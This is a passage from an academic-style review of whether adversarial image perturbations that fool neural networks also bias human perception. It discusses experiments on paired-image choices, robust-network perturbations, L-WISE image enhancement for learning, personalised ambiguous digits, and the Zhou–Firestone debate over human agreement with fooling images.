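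However, participants in a supplementary experiment found the unmirrored images more distorted. If people assume that the stranger-looking vase must be the answer to a strange question, they will agree with the network without seeing anything cat-like. But Veerabadran and colleagues report that the choices in Experiment 3 did not follow perceived distortion.

Experiment 4 gives a more direct answer by reversing the question. If a participant always picks the more distorted version, and in one pair that version was perturbed toward "cat", they will agree with the network when asked about cats but disagree when asked about trucks, and so agree half the time overall. The same is true of sharpness, colour, brightness or any other quality that attracts people whatever the question. Average agreement can exceed 50% only if participants' answers change with the question.

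The same logic has a more formal version in research on visual judgment. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, asked people whether a striped pattern pointed up or down relative to an imagined point on its right. Someone who answers "down" too often may see the pattern as tilted or may just prefer that answer when unsure. In their model, the probability of a clockwise answer for a pattern at angle θ is

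Φ((θ − (δ_D − δ_S)) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, δ_S the sensory bias, δ_D the preference for an answer and σ the noise in the person's judgments. The data from one question can reveal only the difference between δ_D and δ_S. Moving the imagined point to the left swaps the meanings of "up" and "down", which changes the sign of δ_D but leaves δ_S alone. Together, the two questions make it possible to estimate both.

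Linares and colleagues used this method and found a sensory bias in 30 of 32 people and a preference for one answer in 15. Such preferences are common even in very simple tasks, so a good experiment needs a way to exclude them. *The length of a piece of string* applies the same idea to line lengths, asking people which of two lines is longer in one condition and which is shorter in another. The alternating questions in Experiment 4 serve a similar purpose.

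The weakness of Experiment 4 is its question, which makes little sense when neither of two omelettes looks like a cat. Participants may have interpreted it in different ways, but this would mostly add noise and bring the results closer to 50%, so it does not explain why the answers leaned in the predicted direction. However, the instructions mentioned a comparison with a machine, so some participants may have looked for the image that a machine would call a cat, which could produce a real lean.

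People in Experiment 4 may also have chosen correctly without any impression of a specific animal. Each of its four pairs sets an animal against a manufactured object (cat and truck, dog and bottle, elephant and clock, sheep and chair). If perturbations toward animals tend to add fur-like texture or curved lines, and those toward objects add straight edges, people could choose by these features alone. Experiment 3 limits this explanation somewhat, because a mirrored perturbation has just as much texture as the original. But none of the three experiments shows that a perturbation toward "cat" makes people see something more like a cat than like a dog. The 2018 study did find a bias between such similar classes, but with brief exposures and much larger perturbations.

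The team also checked whether a few unusual images produced the whole effect. In Experiment 4, they calculated the bias for each image pair and found that the results were consistent with a normal distribution in almost all conditions. If a small group of pairs had produced an average bias of 6 percentage points by itself, about one pair in eight would have had to convince every participant, and those pairs would have stood out from the rest. The team also looked for a stronger bias where the perturbation was conspicuous, such as a texture added to a plain sky, and found no credible evidence of one. When they randomly shuffled the data, the bias disappeared, as expected if the analysis method had not created it.

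### Agreement on individual images

If people and networks respond to the same features, the pairs that most affect a network should also tend to most affect people. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this by comparing the human bias for each pair with the bias of a network that was not used to make the images. Spearman's ρ, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.13 in Experiment 2, 0.29 in Experiment 3 and 0.18 in Experiment 4 (p < 0.001 for each).

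These correlations are weak, but the human data contain so much chance variation that even a perfect predictor could not have correlated strongly with them. The reported degrees of freedom imply 1,536 image pairs per experiment. In Experiment 4, 389 people who each completed 96 ordinary trials would have given about 24 answers for each pair. With so few answers, each pair's measured bias has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is larger than the average effect. If the true biases had a standard deviation of 5 points, for example, a network that predicted them exactly would reach a correlation of only about 0.44.

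The correlations could also look more meaningful than they are because the 1,536 pairs appear to include all four values of ε. Larger perturbations affect people more, and presumably networks too, so the two rankings would agree somewhat even if people and networks disagreed about which photographs were most effective at any given ε. Separate correlations for each value of ε would be more informative. The combined correlations support some agreement between people and networks, but they don't show how much of it concerns the content of individual images.

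### Whether a forced preference means a changed percept

Experiments 2 to 4 show that perturbations shift how people compare two images. They do not show that the perturbations change the percept, which is what a person consciously sees, in this case an omelette or a cat.

The clearest evidence that people still recognize the original object comes from a supplementary control in which they classified single adversarial images. They made relatively few errors, even at ε = 16. In their own summary of the research, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) likewise write that people still see the original object clearly while machines no longer identify it. Two images of an omelette can differ slightly in how much they resemble a cat without anyone mistaking either for a cat.

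An earlier experiment with handwritten digits also found that people can notice an alteration and still name the image correctly. In *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, Harding, Rajivan and colleagues gave 300 people unlimited time to look at digits altered by a targeted attack. The participants named 94.2% of the altered digits correctly, compared with 96.8% of the unaltered ones, and the size of the alteration did not significantly predict their accuracy. But when they rated how similar an altered digit looked to its original, their ratings fell steadily as the alteration grew. The choices in Experiment 4 are more surprising because they depended on the direction of the alteration as well as its size.

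It is harder to tell whether the omelette looked even slightly different to the participants. Elsayed and Mozer report that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, but give no figures. They cite other research in which weak visual signals influenced people's choices without producing any confidence or awareness. In their example, a person sees a vase of flowers while some activity in the brain carries "a hint of cat". On this account, the perturbation affects visual processing but may never affect what the person consciously sees.

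Choices alone cannot confirm or refute this account. In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem by biasing people's judgments of whether a line was "long" or "short". They used the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is, penalized one kind of mistake, or made one answer correct more often. All three methods shifted participants' choices. On other trials, participants reproduced the length of the line they had just seen. While looking at each line, they did not know which task would follow. Only the illusion changed the lengths they reproduced, so the penalties and unequal frequencies had changed people's answers without changing how long the lines appeared.

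The parallel is imperfect, since penalties and frequencies played no part here and the alternating questions in Experiment 4 make it very likely that the bias came from something in the images. But information in an image can influence a person's choice without noticeably changing how the image looks to them, and a two-way choice gives the same result whether or not the appearance changes. Researchers would need a second measure to distinguish these cases, as in the line experiment. This is difficult with adversarial images because nobody can reproduce the "cat-likeness" of an omelette as they can the length of a line. Confidence ratings for each choice would help, since people who guess correctly more often than chance but feel no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong are probably unaware of what guided them.

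The answer may also depend on ε. Elsayed and Mozer describe a pair with ε = 16 as "more obviously manipulated", and a participant with unlimited time could search such a pair for differences and consciously judge what they resemble. At ε = 2, the two versions look virtually identical, so an unnoticed influence is more plausible. The same small bias could therefore have different causes in different trials.

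Veerabadran and colleagues accept that the strong signal normally determines what people say they see. They claim that the weak signal still reaches human vision and shifts people's judgments in the same direction as networks' judgments, but that only in networks does it override everything else. They do not claim that people process the two signals separately. Experiments 2 to 4 support their claim, which is more modest than saying that the images fool people.

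They also argue that unlimited viewing brings the results closer to natural perception than a brief flash does. The viewing time is more natural, but the task is still unusual, because people outside the laboratory rarely see two versions of a photograph side by side or have to say which looks more like something that appears in neither. Someone who sees a single perturbed photograph has no second version to cancel the strong signal from the original object. In the supplementary test closest to this situation, people mostly named that object.

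## Perturbations from adversarially robust networks

In the untimed experiments, attacks on ensembles shifted people's choices by only a few percentage points. Gaziv and colleagues obtained much larger effects by attacking a single network trained to resist adversarial perturbations. Participants chose the target class about 60% of the time, even though the correct class was among the nine options.

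The study appeared at NeurIPS in 2023 as *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. The preprint had a different title, which used the word "wormholes" for small perturbations that shift a person's perception from one category to a very different one.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its average loss on a collection of photographs. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss on the most damaging version of each photograph that an attacker could make within a fixed limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

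min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{δ ∈ S} J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As before, θ stands for the parameters, x for the image, y for its correct label and J for the loss. S is the set of allowed perturbations δ, such as all those with an L2 size of at most 3, and E is the average over the training images. The inner maximization is an attack that searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is the training, which searches for parameters that keep the loss low even under that attack.

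For each batch of photographs, adversarial training runs several attack steps against the current network, then adjusts the parameters so that the network labels the perturbed images correctly. The next batch needs a fresh attack because a perturbation that worked on the old parameters may fail on the new ones.

Adversarial training protects a network only if the attack used in training comes close to the maximum possible loss. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were very similar and had no outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would seldom find a much higher loss. Under a strong attack, the best networks trained this way classified more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 46% of small colour photographs. These networks are therefore only relatively robust,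 and only against perturbations up to a certain size.

With an L2 budget B, each step of the attack is

δ ← Proj_B(δ + α∇J)

where α sets the size of the step and Proj_B shrinks the whole perturbation whenever its L2 size exceeds B. The attacks in the earlier experiments moved every pixel value by the same amount at each step. Here the change is proportional to the gradient, so the perturbation concentrates on the parts of the image that most affect the network.

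### Why the gradients resemble parts of objects

The gradients of a standard network look like noise to people, whereas those of a robust network follow edges and other visible features of the object. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) explain the difference with a simple classification problem.

Suppose the correct label is either +1 or −1. One strong feature, also always +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 weak features are random, each with an average of 0.04 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on this average.

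An attacker can defeat that classifier by shifting every weak feature by 0.08 in the wrong direction. The average then points to the wrong label, and accuracy drops below 1%. The same shift barely affects the strong feature, which would have to move by more than 1 to change sign. Adversarial training therefore favours a classifier that doesn't use the weak features, even though this limits its accuracy to 95%.

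In a photograph, the weak features may be faint patterns spread over thousands of pixels, and the strong ones may be outlines and distinctive parts. Once a network stops relying on the faint patterns, an attacker has to alter the outlines and parts to change its classification. When Tsipras and colleagues attacked robust networks with perturbations much larger than those used in training, the resulting images often looked like pictures of another class. The same attack on standard networks produced images that looked like noisy copies of the original. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that adversarial training brings networks closer to human vision because people also ignore very small changes to pixels.

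The effect also appears without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's predictions over many noisy copies of an image. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found that training networks directly to have gradients that make sense to people also made the networks more robust.

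Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a geometric explanation. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, so natural images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible images. Suppose that someone adds a little random noise u, with variance σ², to every value of an image x. The network's output f then changes by roughly ∇f · u, and the average squared change is

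E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≈ σ²‖∇f‖²

If the noise contains only directions that lead away from the surface, the same calculation gives σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient that points away from the surface. The ratio of this result to the previous one is the share of the squared gradient norm that comes from those directions. A network that reacts little to noise in those directions therefore has a gradient that runs mostly along the surface, and an attack that follows this gradient will tend to produce natural-looking features.

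Srinivas and colleagues also argue that a network can be too robust, at which point its gradients become less meaningful again. However, they measured this by comparing the gradients with those of image-generating models, not by asking people.

### An experiment with nine possible answers

Recordings from monkeys had already suggested that some neurons are about as sensitive to small perturbations as the units of robust networks. Gaziv and colleagues reasoned that people might have the same weakness and that a robust network could help find it.

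They used four versions of ResNet-50, a common network design. One was a standard network, and the others were adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They computed perturbations on each version at a range of budgets, focusing on those up to 30. For each photograph and budget, they made one untargeted image and eight targeted ones, one for each of the other categories.

The nine categories were dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The team recruited 119 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, after screening them on an easier version of the task. On each trial, a participant saw one image for 200 milliseconds, then a blank screen for another 200, then nine labelled buttons in random positions. The trials had no mask and no time limit for answering. A full session had 100 main trials and 30 others for practice and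 checks.

Some of the checks measured inattention. On ten trials, the image was a plain blue circle or triangle, and two of the buttons carried those labels. The team assumed that anyone who got such a trial wrong had answered at random, and used the errors to estimate each participant's rate of random answers, γ. They then corrected the observed share p̂ of any answer:

p = (p̂ − γ/9) / (1 − γ)

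The average γ was 4.9%, which raises an observed 57.6% to 60%. More than half of the participants had a γ of zero, so the correction has little effect on the results. It is crude for any one person, since a single error in ten trials gives a γ of about 11%.

### How often people changed their answers

Participants misclassified 11.6% of the unaltered photographs. Random noise with an L2 size of 30 raised this to only 13.4%. Untargeted perturbations of the same size from the network trained at a budget of 3 raised it to about 90%. The noise and the perturbations differed only in pattern, so the pattern explains the gap in error rates.

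In the targeted test at the same budget, people named the target class in about 60% of their answers. How often people name that class when they see the unaltered photograph is a better baseline than the 11% expected from random guessing. If the 11.6% of errors on unaltered photographs had been spread evenly over the eight wrong categories, each would have received about 1.5% of the answers.

Perturbations from the standard network had no targeted effect, and the untargeted ones barely raised the error rate. This is consistent with the experiments in which standard networks did influence people, because those attacks used ensembles instead of one network. Those experiments also asked people to choose between two options, which could detect influences too weak to make them reject a correct answer when it was offered.

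The team also tried blending each photograph with a real picture from the target class, up to the same budget. People chose the target class no more often than they did for unaltered photographs. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance, so a budget of 30 allows a blend with less than a quarter of the second picture. Much of that budget is used on backgrounds, lighting and other details that do not help anyone recognise the animal, whereas the robust network's gradient directs it to features that do.

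A larger adversarial training budget did not always help. The network trained at a budget of 3 needed the smallest perturbation budget to make people choose the target class more than 10% of the time, followed by the one trained at 10. The network trained at 1 did worse than blending in real pictures. In the untargeted test, the network trained at 10 also disrupted fewer answers at a given perturbation budget than the one trained at 3. These results fit Srinivas and colleagues' suggestion that networks can be too robust as well as not robust enough, but three training budgets are too few to locate the best level.

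People were still less sensitive than a robust network, typically needing about twice the perturbation to change their answers at the same rate. This gap is much smaller than in the paired-image experiments. For a fair comparison, Gaziv and colleagues tested the images on a second network with the same design and training budget but a different random starting point, because an attack works best on the network it was computed on.

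### Longer viewing times

The supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* describes a test of whether participants would recover the original category if they looked for longer than 200 milliseconds. The test used untargeted perturbations at a budget of 20. The share of changed answers stayed about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, and was similar or modestly higher at 17 milliseconds.

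This is further evidence against the 2018 idea that extra time protects people, since 800 milliseconds without a mask leaves plenty of time for feedback processing. However, the test did not include unlimited viewing. It also did not include targeted images, so it shows that people kept missing the original category, but not that they would keep naming a target category.

### Other starting images and other targets

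The photographs in the main test came from the same collection as the network's training images. To see whether the effect depended on this, the team repeated the targeted test at a budget of 30 with three other kinds of starting image.

| Starting image | Answers that named the target class |
|---|---|
| Photographs from the original collection | 60% |
| Photographs of the same nine categories from elsewhere | 51% |
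| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random pixel noise | 70% |

The results for arbitrary photographs suggest that the method does not require starting images that are familiar or resemble the target. The rate for random noise may be highest because noise contains no original object for participants to see instead of the target. But participants had to choose one of nine animals even if they saw none, so a faint resemblance could have been enough for them to choose the target. Gaziv and colleagues acknowledge that the images made from noise were often unconvincing for some categories.

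The researchers also tried nine new animals as targets, including koala, octopus and zebra. They averaged the network's internal responses to 60 photographs of each animal, then perturbed the starting image to move the network's response toward that average, so they didn't have to train a new classifier. People still tended to choose the intended animal, although less often on average than in the main test.

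In another test, each perturbation aimed at two categories at once, such as frog and bird or primate and fish. Ideally, each category would have received about half of the answers. The results fell short of this, but the answers often favoured the two intended categories, and the team report that many images combined features of both animals instead of placing them side by side. An even split across a set of images could mean either that each image looked like both animals or that some looked like frogs and others like birds. Aiming at three categories within the same perturbation budget was much harder.

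### Which images have such neighbours

The 90% and 60% figures are averages over many images and participants. A rate of 60% could mean that every image worked on 60% of the people who saw it, or that 60% of the images worked on everyone and the rest worked on no one. The team required answers from at least two people per image, which is too few to tell these possibilities apart for a single image.

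Gaziv and colleagues leave open whether every photograph has a nearby image that people would place in another category, and whether every category can be reached from every photograph. They think the 90% figure suggests that such images are common, and the 60% figure suggests that some categories cannot be reached from some photographs. But a failed attack is hard to interpret, because the search may have missed a perturbation that would have worked. The rates are better read as lower limits on human sensitivity, since a network closer to human vision might produce more effective perturbations.

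The study also tested only one network design and mainly one kind of limit on perturbations. It does not claim that human vision becomes robust through anything like adversarial training. The answers alone do not show whether people misperceived the original animal or correctly recognised features that the perturbation had added to the image.

### Making images easier to recognise

If a robust network's gradient points to features that people use, reversing the attack, by perturbing a photograph toward its correct category, should help people categorize it. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *L-WISE*. Gaziv and DiCarlo also worked on the study, so it extends the earlier results but is not an independent replication.

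In the first experiment, 62 people saw photographs of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each. They named 75% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Enhancing the photographs with a robust ResNet-50 raised accuracy to 84% at an L2 budget of 20, with larger gains for harder photographs. Three conventional methods for improving lighting and contrast had no significant effect, even though they changed the images more, with average L2 sizes from 26 to 106.

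These gains help rule out a possible explanation of the 2018 results, that the perturbations merely damaged the image or hid part of it, because such changes should lower accuracy. However, hiding a distracting object can raise accuracy. In one enhanced photograph of an antelope, the perturbation had blurred or nearly erased the buffalo behind it. The enhancement may therefore work partly by strengthening the right features and partly by weakening misleading ones.

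The main experiments tested whether enhanced images could also help people learn unfamiliar categories. Participants learned to distinguish four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or two kinds of colon tissue. The categories had random Greek names so that participants could not use the labels as clues. They completed 128 training trials with feedback, then 40 test trials without it. All test images were new, unaltered and randomly chosen.

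L-WISE enhanced the training images with an L2 budget of 8 in the first block of 16 trials, halved the budget in each new block through the sixth, and then set it to zero. It also selected images by difficulty, measured by the robust network's raw score for the correct category. It drew only on the easiest 10% at first, then gradually admitted harder ones.

Talbot and colleagues report accuracy gains of 33–72%, measured as relative increases in the margin above chance. For moths, accuracy rose from 47% to 60%, where guessing would give 25%. For skin lesions, it rose from 38% to 47%. The gain for colon tissue was the smallest, at 33%, but still significant (p = 0.023). Training also took 20–23% less time for the same number of trials.

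Selection uses the network only to sort ordinary photographs, so the team measured the effect of the perturbations separately for moths and skin lesions, with about 30 participants in most groups.

| Training images | Test accuracy, moths | Test accuracy, skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, with the enhancement fading | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
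| Selected from easy to hard, unaltered | 49% | 44% |
| Selected, in shuffled order, unaltered | 58% | 45% |
| L-WISE (enhanced and selected) | 60% | 47% |

Enhancement alone produced most of the gain in both tasks. The full method did not produce significantly higher accuracy than enhancement alone, or than showing easier images in shuffled order. Because the test images were unaltered, people must have learned something from the enhanced images that also applied to unaltered ones. In one moth species, for example, the enhancement enlarged a distinctive spot on each wing.

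The enhanced images can also mislead learners. When large changes were allowed, enhanced pictures of benign moles all tended to become smooth, uniform blobs. This brings out a real difference from melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, but hides how varied benign moles are. The skin photographs came mostly from people with pale skin, so Talbot and colleagues warn that enhanced images could pass this bias on to medical students.

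### Steering two people toward different answers

Whether the same perturbations work on everyone was still an open question in 2023. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used handwritten digits that could pass for either of two numbers to study differences between people.

They did not add perturbations to existing pictures. Instead, they used a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by gradually removing noise, and steered it with two classifiers that were supposed to disagree. The steering minimised

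H(p₁, q₁) + H(p₂, q₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities for each digit, q₁ and q₂ are the desired probabilities, and H (the cross-entropy) measures how badly they match. If q₁ specifies "3" and q₂ specifies "7", the result is an image near the boundary between the two digits. A second method asked one classifier to give both digits equal probability. The diffusion model kept the images looking like handwriting, so the classifiers did not have to be robust themselves to produce shapes that people could read.

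Wei and colleagues had 400 people each label 500 images with a digit from 0 to 9. They excluded 154 people based on check trials, leaving 246 participants and 116,715 answers to 19,943 images. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers named one of the two intended digits.

The team counted an image as a success if each intended digit also received at least 10% of the answers. This criterion is lenient because each image received about six answers on average. One person disagreeing with the other five would be enough, even by mistake or by guessing.

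The researchers then retrained their classifiers on the participants' answers. Training on the whole group's answers improved predictions by about 20%, and adding one person's answers improved predictions for that person by about another 5%. The personal training helped for 241 of the 246 participants. People therefore differ consistently enough for a network to learn the differences, although these are much smaller than what people have in common.

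In the last experiment, the team tested 18 people in the laboratory and compared them in 18 pairs. Each person first labelled 500 images, and the team trained a personal classifier on their answers. For each pair, the team then generated about 180 images meant to make one person answer with one digit and the other with a different digit. The share of images on which the two people split between the intended digits rose by about 3% compared with the first round. Among those images, the share on which each person gave the answer intended for them rose by about 12%. Both increases were significant (p < 0.001).

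The personal classifiers were thus better at predicting who would give which answer than at making people disagree. This result could arise even if the two people saw the image the same way. If someone tends to answer "3" whenever a digit is unclear, their personal classifier would learn this habit and could exploit it. Wei and colleagues report consistent results for natural images, but their method makes ambiguous pictures from scratch. It is unknown whether a perturbation that turns a clear photograph of a dog into a "cat" for one person would fail on another.

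## Asking people to guess the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess the label a machine had given an image, whereas the experiments described so far asked what an image showed or which of two images looked more like a cat.

Zhou and Firestone were responding to a claim about "fooling images", patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects though most people see no object in them. Anh Nguyen and colleagues published a collection of these patterns in 2015 and called some "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but they had not tested this on people. Zhou and Firestone noticed that many of the patterns made some sense to anyone who knew the label. The "baseball", for example, has red cross-hatching that resembles the stitching on a real ball.

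### Eight experiments on five sets of images

Participants read about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, then tried to work out which answer it had given. Experiment 3b was the only one that didn't mention the machine. Its participants answered the question "What is this?" Zhou and Firestone recruited 1,800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed data from 1,595, after excluding those who did not finish or whose median response time was under a second.

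Two of the five image sets were fooling images made by an evolutionary algorithm. One set had 48 images built from regular, often repeated shapes. The other had 8 images that look like television static, which the algorithm made by setting each pixel separately. The remaining three sets were altered images of real things: 100 handwritten digits, 22 photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and 106 computer models of objects, such as an orange with a texture that made a network label it "power drill".

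The wrong answers offered beside the machine's label are called foils. In the table, "people above chance" is the share of participants who matched the machine more often than expected from guessing, and "images above chance" is the share of images for which participants chose the machine's label more often than expected from guessing. Zhou and Firestone reported the average rate of agreement only for Experiment 1. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated it for all eight experiments from the public data.

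| Experiment | Images | Answers offered | People analysed | People above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regular patterns | Machine's label, one random foil | 185 | 98% | 94% | 74% (50%) |
| 2 | Regular patterns | Machine's first and second choices | 181 | 91% | 71% | 62% (50%) |
| 3a | Regular patterns | All 48 labels | 161 | 88% | 79% | 10% (2%) |
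| 3b | Regular patterns | All 48 labels | 174 | 90% | 81% | 10% (2%) |
| 4 | Static | Eight images for one label | 167 | 81% | 100% | 29% (12.5%) |
| 5 | Altered digits | Nine digits, excluding the original | 164 | 89% | 73% | 16% (11%) |
| 6 | Photographs with a patch | Machine's label, one random foil | 195 | 87% | 100% | 73% (50%) |
| 7 | Textured objects | Machine's label, one random foil | 368 | 83% | 78% | 60% (50%) |

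### How 88% of people can be above chance when agreement is 10%

In Experiment 3a, participants chose among 48 labels for each of 48 images, so someone who guessed would match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it at least twice as above chance, plus half of those who matched it exactly once. If a participant matches the machine with probability q on every trial, the probability of k matches is

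P(k) = C(48, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(48−k)

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of 48. The share of people counted as above chance is then P(2 or more) + ½ · P(1).

Dujmović and colleagues applied this to imaginary blindfolded participants, for whom q is 1/48. About 37% of them would match the machine exactly once and 26% at least twice, so the method would count 45% as above chance. The same formula gives the result for people who do somewhat better than guessing:

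| Trials on which each person matches the machine | People counted as above chance |
|---|---|
| 2.1% (guessing) | 45% |
| 4.2% | 74% |
| 10% | 98% |

In the last row, nearly everyone counts as above chance, but everyone disagrees with the machine on about nine images out of ten. The real data were similar, and none of the 335 people in Experiments 3a and 3b matched the machine on even half of the images.

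The share of people who agree with the machine more often than chance indicates how widespread the effect is, while its size is given by average agreement. An average of 10% is low, but it is almost five times the rate expected from guessing, so these participants got information from the images.

*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a 2019 blog post, counts only people whose own scores were significantly above chance. This stricter count reduces the share to 31% in Experiment 2, 47% in Experiment 3a and 8% in Experiment 4. But it depends heavily on the number of trials. Each person in Experiment 4 had only eight trials and needed at least five matches to pass the post's 99% threshold. Someone who matched the machine on three of the eight images, three times the rate expected from guessing, would not have counted.

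The post also suggests that participants in Experiment 4 improved by elimination, since the same eight images were on the screen in every trial. Agreement rose from trial to trial, which Zhou and Firestone attribute to practice. But elimination cannot explain the whole effect, because agreement was already about 25% at the start, and someone who randomly assigned each label to a different image would still match only one in eight on average.

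### The choice of foils

Random foils can make the task easy. Zhou and Firestone recognised that a person might choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob just because bagels are that colour. In Experiment 2, they therefore used the network's second choice as the foil, which was "pretzel" for this image. Agreement fell from 74% to 62% but remained above chance, and they concluded that people can appreciate "deeper features" of the images.

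Dujmović and colleagues argued that the network's second choice might not be a difficult foil for people, because the network typically gave its first choice a probability of more than 99%. For ten of the 48 patterns, they chose three foils that shared a visible feature with the pattern. For a pattern with a fluorescent orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano", the foils were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". One group of 100 people saw these foils, and another group of 100 saw random ones.

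With random foils, people agreed with the network on 49.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. With competitive foils, agreement was 28.5%, only just above chance (p = 0.003). People would produce this pattern if they used features such as colour to rule out unsuitable labels and then guessed among the rest. Someone who can eliminate two of the three random foils, but cannot choose between the remaining two labels, will agree with the network half the time. With competitive foils, all four labels fit the orange curve, so that person would have to guess among all of them.

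The researchers chose the competitive foils themselves, and people who look for the labels that best fit an image tend to find ones that other people also think fit. The size of the drop is therefore weak evidence of how people would do with a full list of labels. But the network had the same foils among its 1,000 categories and still put more than 99% of the probability on "volcano", so the images contained enough information for the network to single out one category, but not enough for people to do so.

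### The choice of images

Agreement also varied greatly between images. In Experiment 3a, the pattern labelled "chainlink fence" looks like one, and people usually gave it that label. But for three-quarters of the patterns, the most popular answer was not the machine's. On average, the machine's label ranked ninth among the 48 labels.

People and networks might represent some categories, such as fences, similarly, but not others. If so, people should agree with the network's label for any fooling image from one of the shared categories. Nguyen's collection had five images for each category, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the category. They showed the "most like" images to one new group and the "least like" images to another, with random foils. Agreement was well above 25% for the first group and significantly below it for the second,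 although the network was equally confident about both sets.

Some drop was inevitable because people had picked the images for their resemblance or lack of it. The fall below chance is more informative because it means participants preferred a random label to the network's. So agreement on one image does not imply that people and the network share a general idea of the category.

Agreement vanished entirely for two kinds of image:

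- Static-like patterns evolved to fool a network that reads handwritten digits. People chose the network's digit 10.4% of the time, where guessing would give 10%.
- Static-like patterns that Dujmović and colleagues made themselves, by starting from random pixels and following the gradient of AlexNet or a newer network, ResNet-18. Participants had to decide which of three patterns contained a given object. They did no better than guessing, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single image.

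Patterns with regular shapes that fooled the digit network produced slightly more agreement, 13.5%. Dujmović and colleagues note that participants tended to answer "0" or "1". Similarly, people in Experiment 5 answered "8" far too often, according to the blog post. These habits make the results for individual images misleading, because a popular answer will be right whenever it is the target. But they should not raise the average if every digit is the target equally often, so the small excess over chance in both experiments probably came from the images.

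In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues tested whether people are more likely to choose the networks' label for images that fool many networks. They selected 20 fooling images that at least nine of ten networks labeled the same way. People agreed with the networks more often than chance when the foils were random, but less often than chance when the foils were competitive. With competitive foils, a randomly chosen network and person agreed about 10% of the time, whereas two networks agreed more than 90% of the time.

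The team selected existing images that happened to fool many networks instead of optimising images on all ten, so this result does not necessarily contradict the idea that attacking an ensemble makes transfer to people more likely. They also made low agreement more likely by excluding images that looked like real examples of the category and by basing the competitive foils on labels that 20 other people had suggested for the same images.

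### Firestone's reply

Firestone reviewed the reanalysis for eLife, which published his signed comments and the replies alongside *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* His main objection was that he and Zhou had never claimed a high level of agreement. He argued that they had set out to refute the statement that the images were "totally unrecognizable", and that any reliable agreement above chance was enough to do that.

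He compared their method to testing a diet that someone has called totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the claim is false, even if most lose only a pound. Average weight loss could be misleading, because a few people might lose a lot while most gain a little. The comparison is a sound defence of the statistic. Dujmović and colleagues accepted that the statistic is suitable for testing whether agreement exceeds chance, and withdrew the phrase "statistically unsound" from their draft. They also dropped a count of individually significant participants after Firestone pointed out that guessing would produce about 5% on that measure, compared with 45% on the original one.

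They did not accept his account of what the 2019 paper had claimed. The paper had described "surprisingly universal agreement" and used Experiment 2 to argue that superficial features did not explain it. Nguyen and colleagues had written only that it is *possible* to make totally unrecognisable images, and the two kinds of image that people labelled at chance confirm this.

Firestone also argued that the experiment with the most and least similar images supported him, because he and Zhou had predicted that an attack would produce some images that people can decipher and some that they can't. He accepted that people performed at chance on the patterns made by following a gradient, but suggested that human eyes may not be sharp enough to see the relevant detail. He cited the 2018 images made with an artificial retina, although Veerabadran and colleagues could not confirm that the retina helped.

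Few people chose the machine's label, "lesser panda", for one pattern. Firestone suspected that people did not know the name and would have chosen "red panda", because the pattern has a red patch in the middle. Dujmović and colleagues replied that this would prove their point about superficial features such as colour.

### Competence and performance

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives a more general reason not to read too much into a network's strange answers. Linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they manage to do. Babies seem to know nothing about gravity when they clumsily drop their toys, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which shows that they do know something about it.

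A network's fixed list of labels may hide its competence in a similar way. A person can describe a fooling image as black and white bars on a swirling background. AlexNet has to choose one of its categories, and "crossword puzzle" may be the best available. Firestone's remedy is to place the same restriction on people, as the label-guessing experiments did. Even the network's high confidence may mean only that one label fits better than the others, because of the way it converts its raw scores s into probabilities:

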